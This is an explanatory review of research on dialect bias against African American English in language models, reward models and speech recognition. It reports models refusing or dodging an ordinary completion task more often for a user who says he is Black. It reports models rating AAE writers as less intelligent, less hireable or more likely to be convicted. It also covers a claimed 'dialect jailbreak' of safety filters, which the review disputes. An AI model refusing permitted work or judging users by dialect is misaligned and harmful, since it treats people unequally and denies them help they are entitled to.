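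Much of the AAE that does get into training data is unlike everyday speech. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of AAE were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and the rest included advertisements in which companies imitated AAE. A model trained on these texts might learn some of the dialect's vocabulary but little about how someone would use the dialect to ask for help with a maths problem.

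Filtering removes some of the AAE. C4's developers deleted pages that contained any word on a list of offensive terms. This removed about 37% of the documents the classifier had labelled as AAE, but only about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score text for things like quality, language or toxicity. Thirteen of them scored web pages in AAE lower than those in MAE.

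The filters' scores may partly reflect the type of text on each page, because an AAE page is more likely to be song lyrics and an MAE page more likely to be an article. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of AAE speakers in conversation higher than AAE tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so changing the filters alone would not supply much everyday AAE.

None of this proves that the scarcity of natural AAE in training data causes the loss in accuracy. The developers of models such as GPT-5.5 don't publish their training data, and Deas and colleagues studied the collections without training models on them. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of natural AAE and compare their scores on ReDial.

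### Do reward models prefer MAE?

After a language model has learned to predict text, many developers train it further with a reward model. They train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score, and then use its scores to teach the language model which answers to give. A reward model that misjudges African American English could therefore pass its errors on to the language model.

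Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. After they used software to convert the questions and answers into AAE, the models chose the better answer about 4 percentage points less often, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For example, one model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that gave out a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

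All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the MAE versions of answers, even when the question was in AAE. But this pattern disappeared on 2,365 pairs of human-written MAE and AAE texts, mostly tweets. Six models scored the MAE texts higher, nine scored the AAE texts higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts weren't answers to questions, so they differ from what reward models usually score. Still, the result suggests that some of the original gap arose because the computer-generated text was awkward.

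Yang tested ten other reward models on ReDial. On average, they gave higher scores when coding problems were in MAE and when logic and planning problems were in AAE. All the differences were small, and the one in maths was not significant.

The two studies are compatible because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, while Mire and colleagues compared answers in different dialects. Training usually depends on which of several answers to the same question scores highest. If asking in AAE adds half a point to every answer's score, the same answer still scores highest and the language model learns the same thing. A score difference between AAE and MAE answers to the same question can change which answer scores highest, and so change what the model learns. Mire and colleagues therefore measured the more consequential kind of bias, but their evidence for it comes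 mainly from artificial AAE.

It is also unclear whether a reward model should favour AAE answers to AAE questions. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Choosing the wrong answer because the question is in AAE is much harder to defend than preferring answers in standard English.

### Is the AAE in these tests realistic?

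Researchers often use software to convert texts into African American English because hiring people to rewrite thousands of them is slow and expensive. The best-known tools are VALUE and its successor Multi-VALUE, which covers many dialects of English. They apply grammatical rules, such as deleting "is" or turning "anything" into "nothing" after a negative. Mire and colleagues used VALUE and then a second program that changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

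AAE speakers judged each of VALUE's rules acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But a text with several changes is more likely to contain an error. If five changes each had an independent 91.4% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only about 64% of the time (0.914⁵). AAE speakers rated the naturalness of the spelling program's output at only 3.01 out of 5.

Artificial AAE can make a bias look either larger or smaller. In the tests of reward models, it produced a strong preference for MAE that didn't appear with human-written texts. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, applying grammatical rules to the MAE problems lowered accuracy less than human rewrites did, perhaps partly because the rules miss differences in phrasing. For example, a human rewrite changed "encode the final answer" to "wrap that answer up". Words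 and word pieces typical of the rewrites, such as "up" and "gotta", predicted GPT-4o's losses in accuracy somewhat better than 12 textbook features of AAE did.

Converting text to AAE with a language model seems to avoid some of the awkwardness. AAE speakers rated the realism of Zhou and colleagues' conversions 7.97 out of 10 on average. But a language model may also produce a stereotyped version of the dialect, and a test built from that text would then measure how well other models handle the stereotyped version.

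Models have trouble with AAE that people wrote or spoke naturally, as well as with artificial AAE text. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested six models on texts from a variety of regions and settings, and the models did worse in AAE than in MAE at tasks such as predicting a missing phrase. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Native speakers who rated the responses found more problems when the text was in a non-standard variety. Neither study shows how many reasoning problems a current model would get wrong.

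ReDial's rewrites are more natural than the output of grammatical rules, but they may not be typical of how AAE speakers write to a chatbot. Of the 11 annotators who gave their details, nine were men, and all were aged 23 to 35 and had degrees. They were also translating textbook problems, whereas many AAE speakers switch towards MAE when they use language technology. In tests that applied grammatical rules to the MAE problems, accuracy generally fell further as the number of AAE features increased. Models may therefore lose less accuracy than the ReDial scores suggest when a speaker uses only one or two of these features.

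## How do models imitate African American English and judge the people who use it?

A language model may solve a problem written in AAE and still associate the dialect with laziness or crime. Hofmann and colleagues found such associations in 12 models, the newest of which was the 2023 version of GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its associations were all positive. These models are now obsolete, but tests from 2026 show that newer ones also rate people lower when they write in AAE.

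### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have used the matched guise technique since 1960. They play listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and ask what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listener with a language model and the recordings with text.

They started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with an MAE translation. They put one version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. Then they did the same with the other version. The prompt never mentions race. An adjective's association with AAE is the average, over all the pairs, of

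ln(probability after the AAE version / probability after the MAE version)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE tweet and 0.01 after the MAE one, the value for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model associates the word more with AAE if the average over all pairs is positive, and more with MAE if it is negative.

The researchers used several prompts, because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions. They also repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This comparison is less controlled, since people may tweet about different things in different dialects, but it is closer to what a real system would receive. The two tests gave similar results, and the main figures combine them.

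These were the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly to African Americans and to AAE:

| Model | When the prompt named African Americans | When the prompt contained AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
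| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues call a model's associations with the named group overt stereotypes and its associations with the dialect covert stereotypes. They compared both with surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 that recorded Americans' stereotypes of African Americans. The covert stereotypes were closest to those in the 1933 survey and even more negative. But the people surveyed were responding to the name of a group, while the models were responding to tweets. A fairer comparison would give people the same tweets and ask them to describe the writers.

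The translations may also have changed more than the dialect, so the researchers tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be", "finna" and writing "-in" for "-ing". All eight strengthened the stereotypes.

### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association was −0.046, so the models gave a typical job a probability about 4.5% lower after AAE text. The jobs they linked least to AAE included professor, psychologist and economist, and the jobs they linked most included cook, soldier and guard. Association with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

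They also invented trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They counted a conviction when the model gave "convicted" a higher probability than "acquitted". For first-degree murder, they compared the probabilities of life and death sentences in the same way.

| Outcome | AAE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

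Convicting 62% of defendants because of an unrelated tweet would be unjustified whatever dialect the tweet was in. The differences are good evidence that the models associated AAE with crime, but they can't show how much a defendant's dialect would matter alongside real evidence.

### The effect of human feedback

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, but not GPT-3, on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjectives that the two models associated with African Americans (overt stereotypes) and with speakers of African American English (covert stereotypes), using favourability ratings from −2 to 2. The average rating for overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For covert stereotypes it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that human feedback had taught the model to hide its prejudice. This is probably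 because raters notice an insult to African Americans but not a slightly lower opinion of someone who writes "they be".

This comparison used only 18 measurements for each type of stereotype, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback. Larger models predicted AAE text better and had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones.

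### The same gap in newer models

Törnberg also asked his 19 models, including GPT-5, about the writers of 15 short introductions. When an introduction was in AAE, the models classified its writer as hireable 30.5 percentage points less often, as educated 69 points less often and as intelligent 18 points less often.

In a separate experiment with names, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for discrimination by name, which is easy to test for. An audit that only changed the names on applications would miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

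The largest gap, 77 points, was for whether the text had a professional tone. This is weaker evidence of prejudice, because a casual message in MAE might also lack a professional tone. Judging someone less intelligent because of their grammar is harder to justify.

### Prejudice or unfamiliar text?

Models predict AAE less well than MAE, and unfamiliar text could change their word probabilities for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Abdullah and Orji (2026) provide some evidence of this in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in AAE, MAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

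AAE raised the average log probability of negative adjectives by 0.154, making them about 17% more likely, and lowered that of positive adjectives by 0.117. The shift in negative adjectives has a Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) of 0.184. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Some individual shifts are hard to interpret as stereotypes. For roommates, AAE raised the log probability of "dirty" by 0.277, but it also raised that of "clean" by 0.203. "Dirty" became 32% more likely, but its probability relative to "clean" rose by only about 8%. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and one who likes blue, the shifts were only modestly smaller.

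Their results for the Nigerian varieties suggest that models respond to a variety's prestige as well as to race. Models linked negative adjectives to Nigerian Pidgin more than to MAE, but to Nigerian Standard English less than to MAE. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and those in Nigerian Standard English were the easiest of the four varieties to predict. Negative associations were stronger for varieties that were harder to predict (*r* = 0.92), so the effects of prestige and familiarity are difficult to separate. Four varieties are also too few to establish a general relationship.

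Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for Törnberg's results. His models answered yes-or-no questions. For AAE, they said yes less often to favourable questions, such as whether the writer was intelligent, and more often to unfavourable ones, such as whether the message was angry. If the models just tended to say yes more often to unfamiliar text, they would have done so for both kinds of question.

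### Comparing two speakers side by side

Employers usually compare applicants instead of judging each one alone, so *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the tweets in the 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Each prompt contained either one tweet or both versions together.

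The models favoured MAE even when they rated tweets separately. The effect was largest for traits closely related to language, with a *d* of 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was, compared with less than 0.2 for determination. Showing both tweets together increased DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by an average of 52% and widened most of the gaps in the other two models. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

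If the differences between paired ratings follow a bell curve, the MAE version would get the higher rating in about 73% of pairs with a *d* of 0.6, and in about 58% with a *d* of 0.2. If dialect made no difference, it would get the higher rating in 50% of pairs.

The side-by-side test probably overstates how much dialect would affect real job applicants. Its two tweets say the same thing, so dialect is almost the only difference a model can use to rate them. Two applicants would also differ in experience and skills.

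When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini compared the tweets side by side, telling them which tweet was in AAE made their bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt stereotypes were more positive. But both findings can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people and showed no dialect, while this prompt named a dialect and included the AAE text.

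The researchers also trained Llama to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the MAE version. Afterward, the gap between AAE and MAE ratings shrank for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Training a model to treat people equally in one situation may not carry over to another.

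### Sounding Black and saying so

Chatbot users rarely state their race, but their dialect may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate these two signals. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others left this out and gave the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or MAE.

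Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. With the AAE instruction and no stated identity, its refusal rate differed from the MAE rate by only 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak" in which AAE gets around the model's safety filters.

The counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that describing the user caused the problem and describing him as Black made it worse. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, Gemma avoided the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAE and 95 times when it was in plain MAE. AAE therefore didn't get Gemma to do anything it would not have done in MAE.

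The other effects were tiny. Haq and Saldías measured how closely each answer matched Wikipedia and how negative it was, and the average differences between racial groups were mostly below 0.01 on scales that run to about 1. The only AAE in the experiment was a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which the researchers drafted with a language model, so the results may not apply to people who write AAE naturally.

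### Would a deployed system make the same decisions?

People's judgements about a dialect affect real decisions. Abdullah and Orji describe an experiment by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in MAE, AAE and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments when using AAE or Chicano English. None of the studies of language models tracked how a model's decision affected a real applicant, tenant or defendant.

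Most of them also gave the model little information besides a tweet. In a real job application, qualifications could outweigh dialect, and many AAE speakers would write the application in MAE anyway. The risk is greater where systems analyse everyday writing, such as applicants' social media posts. A small bias can also matter a great deal when a system ranks many similar candidates and an employer interviews only the top few.

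Törnberg's experiment is closest to actual use, because researchers and companies already ask models to label text in this way. If they used such labels to study who sounds educated or hireable, their results would contain the same bias. For hiring and criminal justice, the evidence is a good reason to test a system before using it, but it isn't enough to predict how many people would get a different decision.

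### How models write AAE

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text by three models with interviews and tweets by people. Each model wrote 1,000 life stories in the style of an interview and about 187,500 tweets. Software then counted seven features of AAE. The table shows how often three of them occurred per 10,000 sentences.

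| Feature | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be", interviews | 29.7 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Negative concord, interviews | 514.9 | 22.6 | 231.4 | 188.5 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85.2 | 0.7 | 159.4 | 253.9 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44.1 | 87.9 | 4.3 | 35.8 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 249.8 | 205.0 | 267.3 | 71.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242.3 | 116.3 | 880.5 | 201.8 |

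Models overuse some features of AAE and underuse others. In tweets, Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did but hardly used habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did.

The interview figures are harder to interpret than the tweet figures because only the tweet prompt called for AAE. The interview prompt had the model play an African American from a particular city, so a story in MAE would be a reasonable response. The software that counted the features may also be unreliable. Its accuracy for habitual "be" was 99%, but the feature appears in only about 0.3% of interview sentences, so a program that never detected it would be right about 99.7% of the time.

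The life stories also contained stereotypes. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out. The tone was nevertheless upbeat. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini's sentences averaged 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the real interviews. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The researchers didn't ask for stories about white characters or count how often the real interviewees described hardship, so the amount of stereotyping is uncertain. Still, the models were given little information about each character except race, gender and city, and they kept producing similar lives.

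### Recognising AAE and continuing it

A model might write little AAE because it doesn't recognise the dialect. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested recognition and writing separately in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, using 100 excerpts from interviews in which both speakers were African American and knew each other well. They used GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning mode.

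The first task was to detect whether each excerpt contained any of five features, such as habitual "be" or a missing copula. Using instructions it had generated, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. The models rarely missed AAE but often detected it where a linguist did not.

The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times, guided by a short summary of what the real speaker had said. At least one of the five features appeared in 14% of the real turns, 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 7.1% of Gemini's without reasoning. The rate was lowest, at 5.0%, for Gemini with reasoning, which had been best at recognising AAE.

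The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%. The summaries were also in MAE, which may have encouraged the models to use it. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that reasoning favours MAE because developers train it largely on maths, logic and code, but they did not test this.

A linguist then compared 200 pairs of these turns without knowing which model had written them. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4.1 mini won 76% of its comparisons with Gemini without reasoning and 72% of those with Gemini with reasoning. Gemini with reasoning won 61% of its comparisons with the version without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. These preferences are weak evidence of what AAE speakers would want, because the linguist was not an AAE speaker and may simply have preferred longer turns, which won 72% of the comparisons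 that were not ties.

Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, found a similar preference for MAE in six open-weight models. They split tweets in two and asked the models which of two endings better fitted the first half. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Most models also chose MAE more often across the whole dataset. Gemma 3, however, chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

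The researchers reduced this preference without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of AAE and MAE text, and added it to four of the model's layers as it generated text. Phi-4 then chose the AAE ending for AAE texts 58.3% of the time, up from 39.3%. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They also found that the adjusted version exaggerated the dialect less often (5.1% of cases, versus 35.2% for the original).

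### Should a model answer in AAE?

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 rate AAE written by models. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. They tended to prefer MAE as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. Given suitable prompts and examples, the models produced text that participants found about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans speaking. This is compatible with Dunlap and McCoy's counts, since Dunlap and McCoy included no examples in their prompts and readers may not notice when a model overuses one feature.

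Other research suggests caution about making models imitate AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that AAE speakers liked text chatbots less the more AAE the chatbots used. They also cite Basoah and colleagues (2025), whose Black participants felt alienated both by AI writing tools that failed to recognise AAE and by tools that tried to imitate it. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT models to match the writer's variety of English, the answers became more stereotyped and showed less understanding of the message.

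De Timmerman and colleagues nevertheless argue that models should adapt to AAE without being asked, because otherwise its speakers have to do extra work to get equal treatment. But a model that switches to AAE unprompted is guessing what the user wants, and the people in these studies often didn't want it. Dunlap and McCoy raise the further concern that companies could profit from imitating Black speech without crediting or paying the people whose words they used.

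A sensible default is for a model to understand AAE fully, reply in MAE, and use AAE when the user asks for it. When a user asks it to edit text in AAE, for example to shorten a message, the model should keep the dialect, because the words belong to the user, who has not asked for a translation.

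## Why does speech recognition make more errors for Black Americans?

A speech recognition system has to handle both the pronunciation and the grammar of African American English (AAE). In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The problem persists in more recent tests. In April 2026, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, and every one made the most errors for Black speakers.

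### Five commercial systems in 2020

The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and those with white speakers came from a similar collection in California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds, then matched the two groups by age, gender and snippet length, which left 2,141 snippets from each group.

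All five systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a word error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%).

If a transcript with a WER above 50% counts as unusable, the systems produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

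Error rates also varied a lot between places. The dialect density in this table is the number of AAE features per word, including pronunciation features, measured in a sample of 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites.

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
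| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | – |

The Black speakers in Rochester used few features of AAE, and their error rate was close to that of the white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the systems had trouble with AAE and not with Black voices in general, although 13 people are a small sample.

### Sound or grammar?

Speech recognisers of that period generally combined two models. An acoustic model estimated which sounds the speaker had made, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow each other. If a recording fitted both "I can't wait" and "I can't weight", the language model would rate the first as more likely. Either model could have caused the gap, and the companies hadn't published them, so Koenecke and colleagues looked for indirect evidence.

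Gaps in the systems' vocabularies don't explain why they made more errors for Black speakers. The vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that white speakers said.

Next they measured how well three public language models predicted the human transcripts. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = *e*^*L*

where *L* is the model's average loss per word. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so it found the Black speakers' words easier to predict. The other two models showed the same pattern.

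AAE grammar did make individual phrases harder to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers think the Black speakers' smaller vocabulary outweighed this effect (they used 5,651 different words, compared with 6,280 for the white speakers). The averages therefore don't rule out grammar as a cause of some errors, since a language model could predict most of a person's speech well and still turn "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor".

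The best evidence came from 206 identical short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", spoken by both Black and white people. Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech by Black people.

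The ratio of error rates between the groups was about as large for these phrases as for the full snippets, so sound alone could produce a gap of this size. But phrases that both groups used contain little AAE grammar, so they can't show how many errors grammar adds. "Sound" also includes recording quality, which differed between places.

### Cassettes and digital recordings

The Princeville interviews were on cassette tape, while the other four sets were digital. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) calls this "confounding by provenance". Recordings from different sources differ in both dialect and sound quality, so it is hard to tell which one causes the errors.

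On a later release of the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 56% for speakers from Princeville, but only 25% to 27% for speakers from two places in Georgia. Its error rate was 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville taken from a documentary film with professional sound.

Poor recordings could therefore explain much of Princeville's high error rate. But the interviews and the film may differ in more than sound quality. Film-makers tend to keep the clearest speakers, and people may speak more carefully in front of a camera. Princeville's language is also unusual. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts from each of the other places, every model predicted Princeville's transcripts less well than those from any other place it hadn't been trained on.

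Audio tape can't explain the whole gap measured in 2020, because the Washington, D.C., interviews in that test were recorded digitally and still had a median word error rate of 31%. Region might explain some of the gap, since all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States.

Two later experiments used more comparable recordings. *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 18 Black and 16 white maths tutors from the same online platform, matched for background noise, age, gender and length. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, which can inflate the WER, but the gap remained on a measure that limits this effect (31% and 24%). The gap also remained when the researchers extracted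 short phrases that both groups had said and transcribed them separately (58% and 52%).

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from the Pacific Northwest who all read the same list of words. In 2022, four commercial systems had an average word error rate of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. IBM's system had a rate of 21% for both groups. Each group had only four speakers, so one person who was hard to transcribe could have changed these averages considerably.

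The gaps in both experiments are smaller than in 2020. Better matching may be one reason, but the speakers also differed. Tutors at work and people reading word lists probably use less AAE than people chatting in an interview.

### Nine models and the same prompts

Ginjala and colleagues used Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of about 26,470 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of prompts. The table gives each model's word error rate (WER) for white and Black speakers. The oldest model, wav2vec 2.0, has no language model. Whisper learned to predict text from the transcripts in its training data, and the other five use a large language model (LLM) already trained on text alone.

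| Model | Language model | White | Black | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | None | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | From transcripts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | From transcripts | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | From transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
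| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite Speech 2B | LLM | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | LLM | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Qwen3, the larger model, is fairer than the older wav2vec 2.0 if one measures the difference in error rates between Black and white speakers, but less fair if one measures the ratio. With wav2vec 2.0, the error rate for Black speakers is 15.3 points higher than for white speakers, or 1.6 times as high. With Qwen3, it is only 5.7 points higher, but three times as high. The ratio is lower for wav2vec 2.0 because its error rate is high for both groups.

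Qwen3 makes about a fifth as many errors for Black speakers as wav2vec 2.0 does, so it is the better choice for a Black user who wants to dictate a message. The ratio of Black speakers' error rate to other speakers' matters more when people compete, for example if an employer uses automatic transcripts to compare job interviews.

Whisper large-v3 has almost no gap between Black and white speakers. It is the only one of the nine models whose 95% confidence intervals for WER overlap, at 8.2% to 10.6% for white speakers and 9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers. The gap is small partly because Whisper does poorly for white speakers. Their WER is nearly three times that of Asian speakers (3.3%), and Ginjala and colleagues don't explain why. Black speakers still get fewer errors from the larger Qwen3 model than from Whisper. All the intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers treated each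 recording as independent, although one person can make many recordings.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLMs don't make the gap worse, although LLMs have learned mostly from standard written English. Their measure divides the highest WER among seven ethnic groups by the lowest, which gives 2.28 for the larger Granite model and 3.13 to 4.04 for the Whisper models. But for Whisper, Asian speakers have the lowest WER. The ratio of Black speakers' WER to white speakers' is 1.3 to 3.7 for the models with LLMs and 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper. The models also learned from different recordings, so the test can't show whether LLMs narrow or widen the gap.

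Speakers in Fair-Speech read fixed prompts, so the results reflect differences in accent and not in vocabulary or grammar, such as the habitual "be" of AAE. People tend to speak more formally when they read aloud, so the gap may well be larger in conversation.

Other differences between the groups could still contribute to the racial gap. All nine models did worse for men than for women. The larger Qwen3 model had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women. If the Black participants included more men, or had worse microphones, the gap would widen. Ginjala and colleagues don't report matching the groups on sex or microphone quality.

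### Dropped consonants and habitual "be"

African American English pronunciation can make a word sound more like other words. In consonant cluster reduction, which occurs in many varieties of English, a speaker drops the last of two consonants, so "test" sounds like "tes". This shorter form differs by one sound from 21 words, including "guess" and "ten", so a speech recogniser is more likely to confuse it with another word.

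Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured the effect by running wav2vec 2.0 on interviews from the late 1960s with 68 AAE speakers in Washington, DC. Dropping the consonant raised the WER by about 3 percentage points, and saying "-in" instead of "-ing" raised it by 3 to 4. Both effects were statistically significant but small. For comparison, they cite Chang and colleagues' finding of an overall WER of 52.8% for wav2vec 2.0 on CORAAL. Software labeled which consonants the speakers had dropped, and no one checked the labels, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

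Context can help a system choose the right word. Without a separate language model, 7.9% of the errors on the words Mojarad and Tang studied were "neighbours", words that differ by one sound from what the speaker said. With a language model, that share fell to 3.3%, and total errors fell from 12,734 to 8,283.

That is a drop of about 35%, but new speakers would probably benefit less, because the researchers had trained the language model on transcripts of the same interviews they used for the test, along with others from Washington. The low share of neighbours also shows that most errors had some other cause.

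A dropped consonant may still leave traces that a model can use. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), by the same researchers, looked for these traces in both models. It trained a simple classifier on their internal representations of the "n" that remains when a speaker drops the last consonant of a word ending in "nt" or "nd". On fully pronounced words, the classifier's best accuracy in telling "nt" from "nd" was 93% to 96%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

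Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models represent the reduced form as a variant of the full one. The training and test sets had different speakers but shared words, so the classifier may instead have learned to recognise particular words, such as "and". Either way, the models seem to have much of the information they need to write the correct word. Some errors may therefore arise later, when a model turns its representation of the sound into text.

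Vowels may also contribute. Scott and colleagues argue, with little evidence, that they matter more than consonants, and give the example of systems writing "cot" when a speaker said "caught". Apple's system made 1,854 errors for African American speakers, but only 13 coincided with any of the three features the researchers compared in detail, two of which involve vowels.

Habitual "be" is the best-studied grammatical cause. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, describes an experiment in which Martin and Tang found that DeepSpeech and Google's speech recogniser both recognised habitual "be" less reliably than other uses of "be". A likely reason is that "be" usually follows a word such as "will" or "to" in Mainstream American English (MAE), so a system trained mostly on MAE assigns a low probability to "they be".

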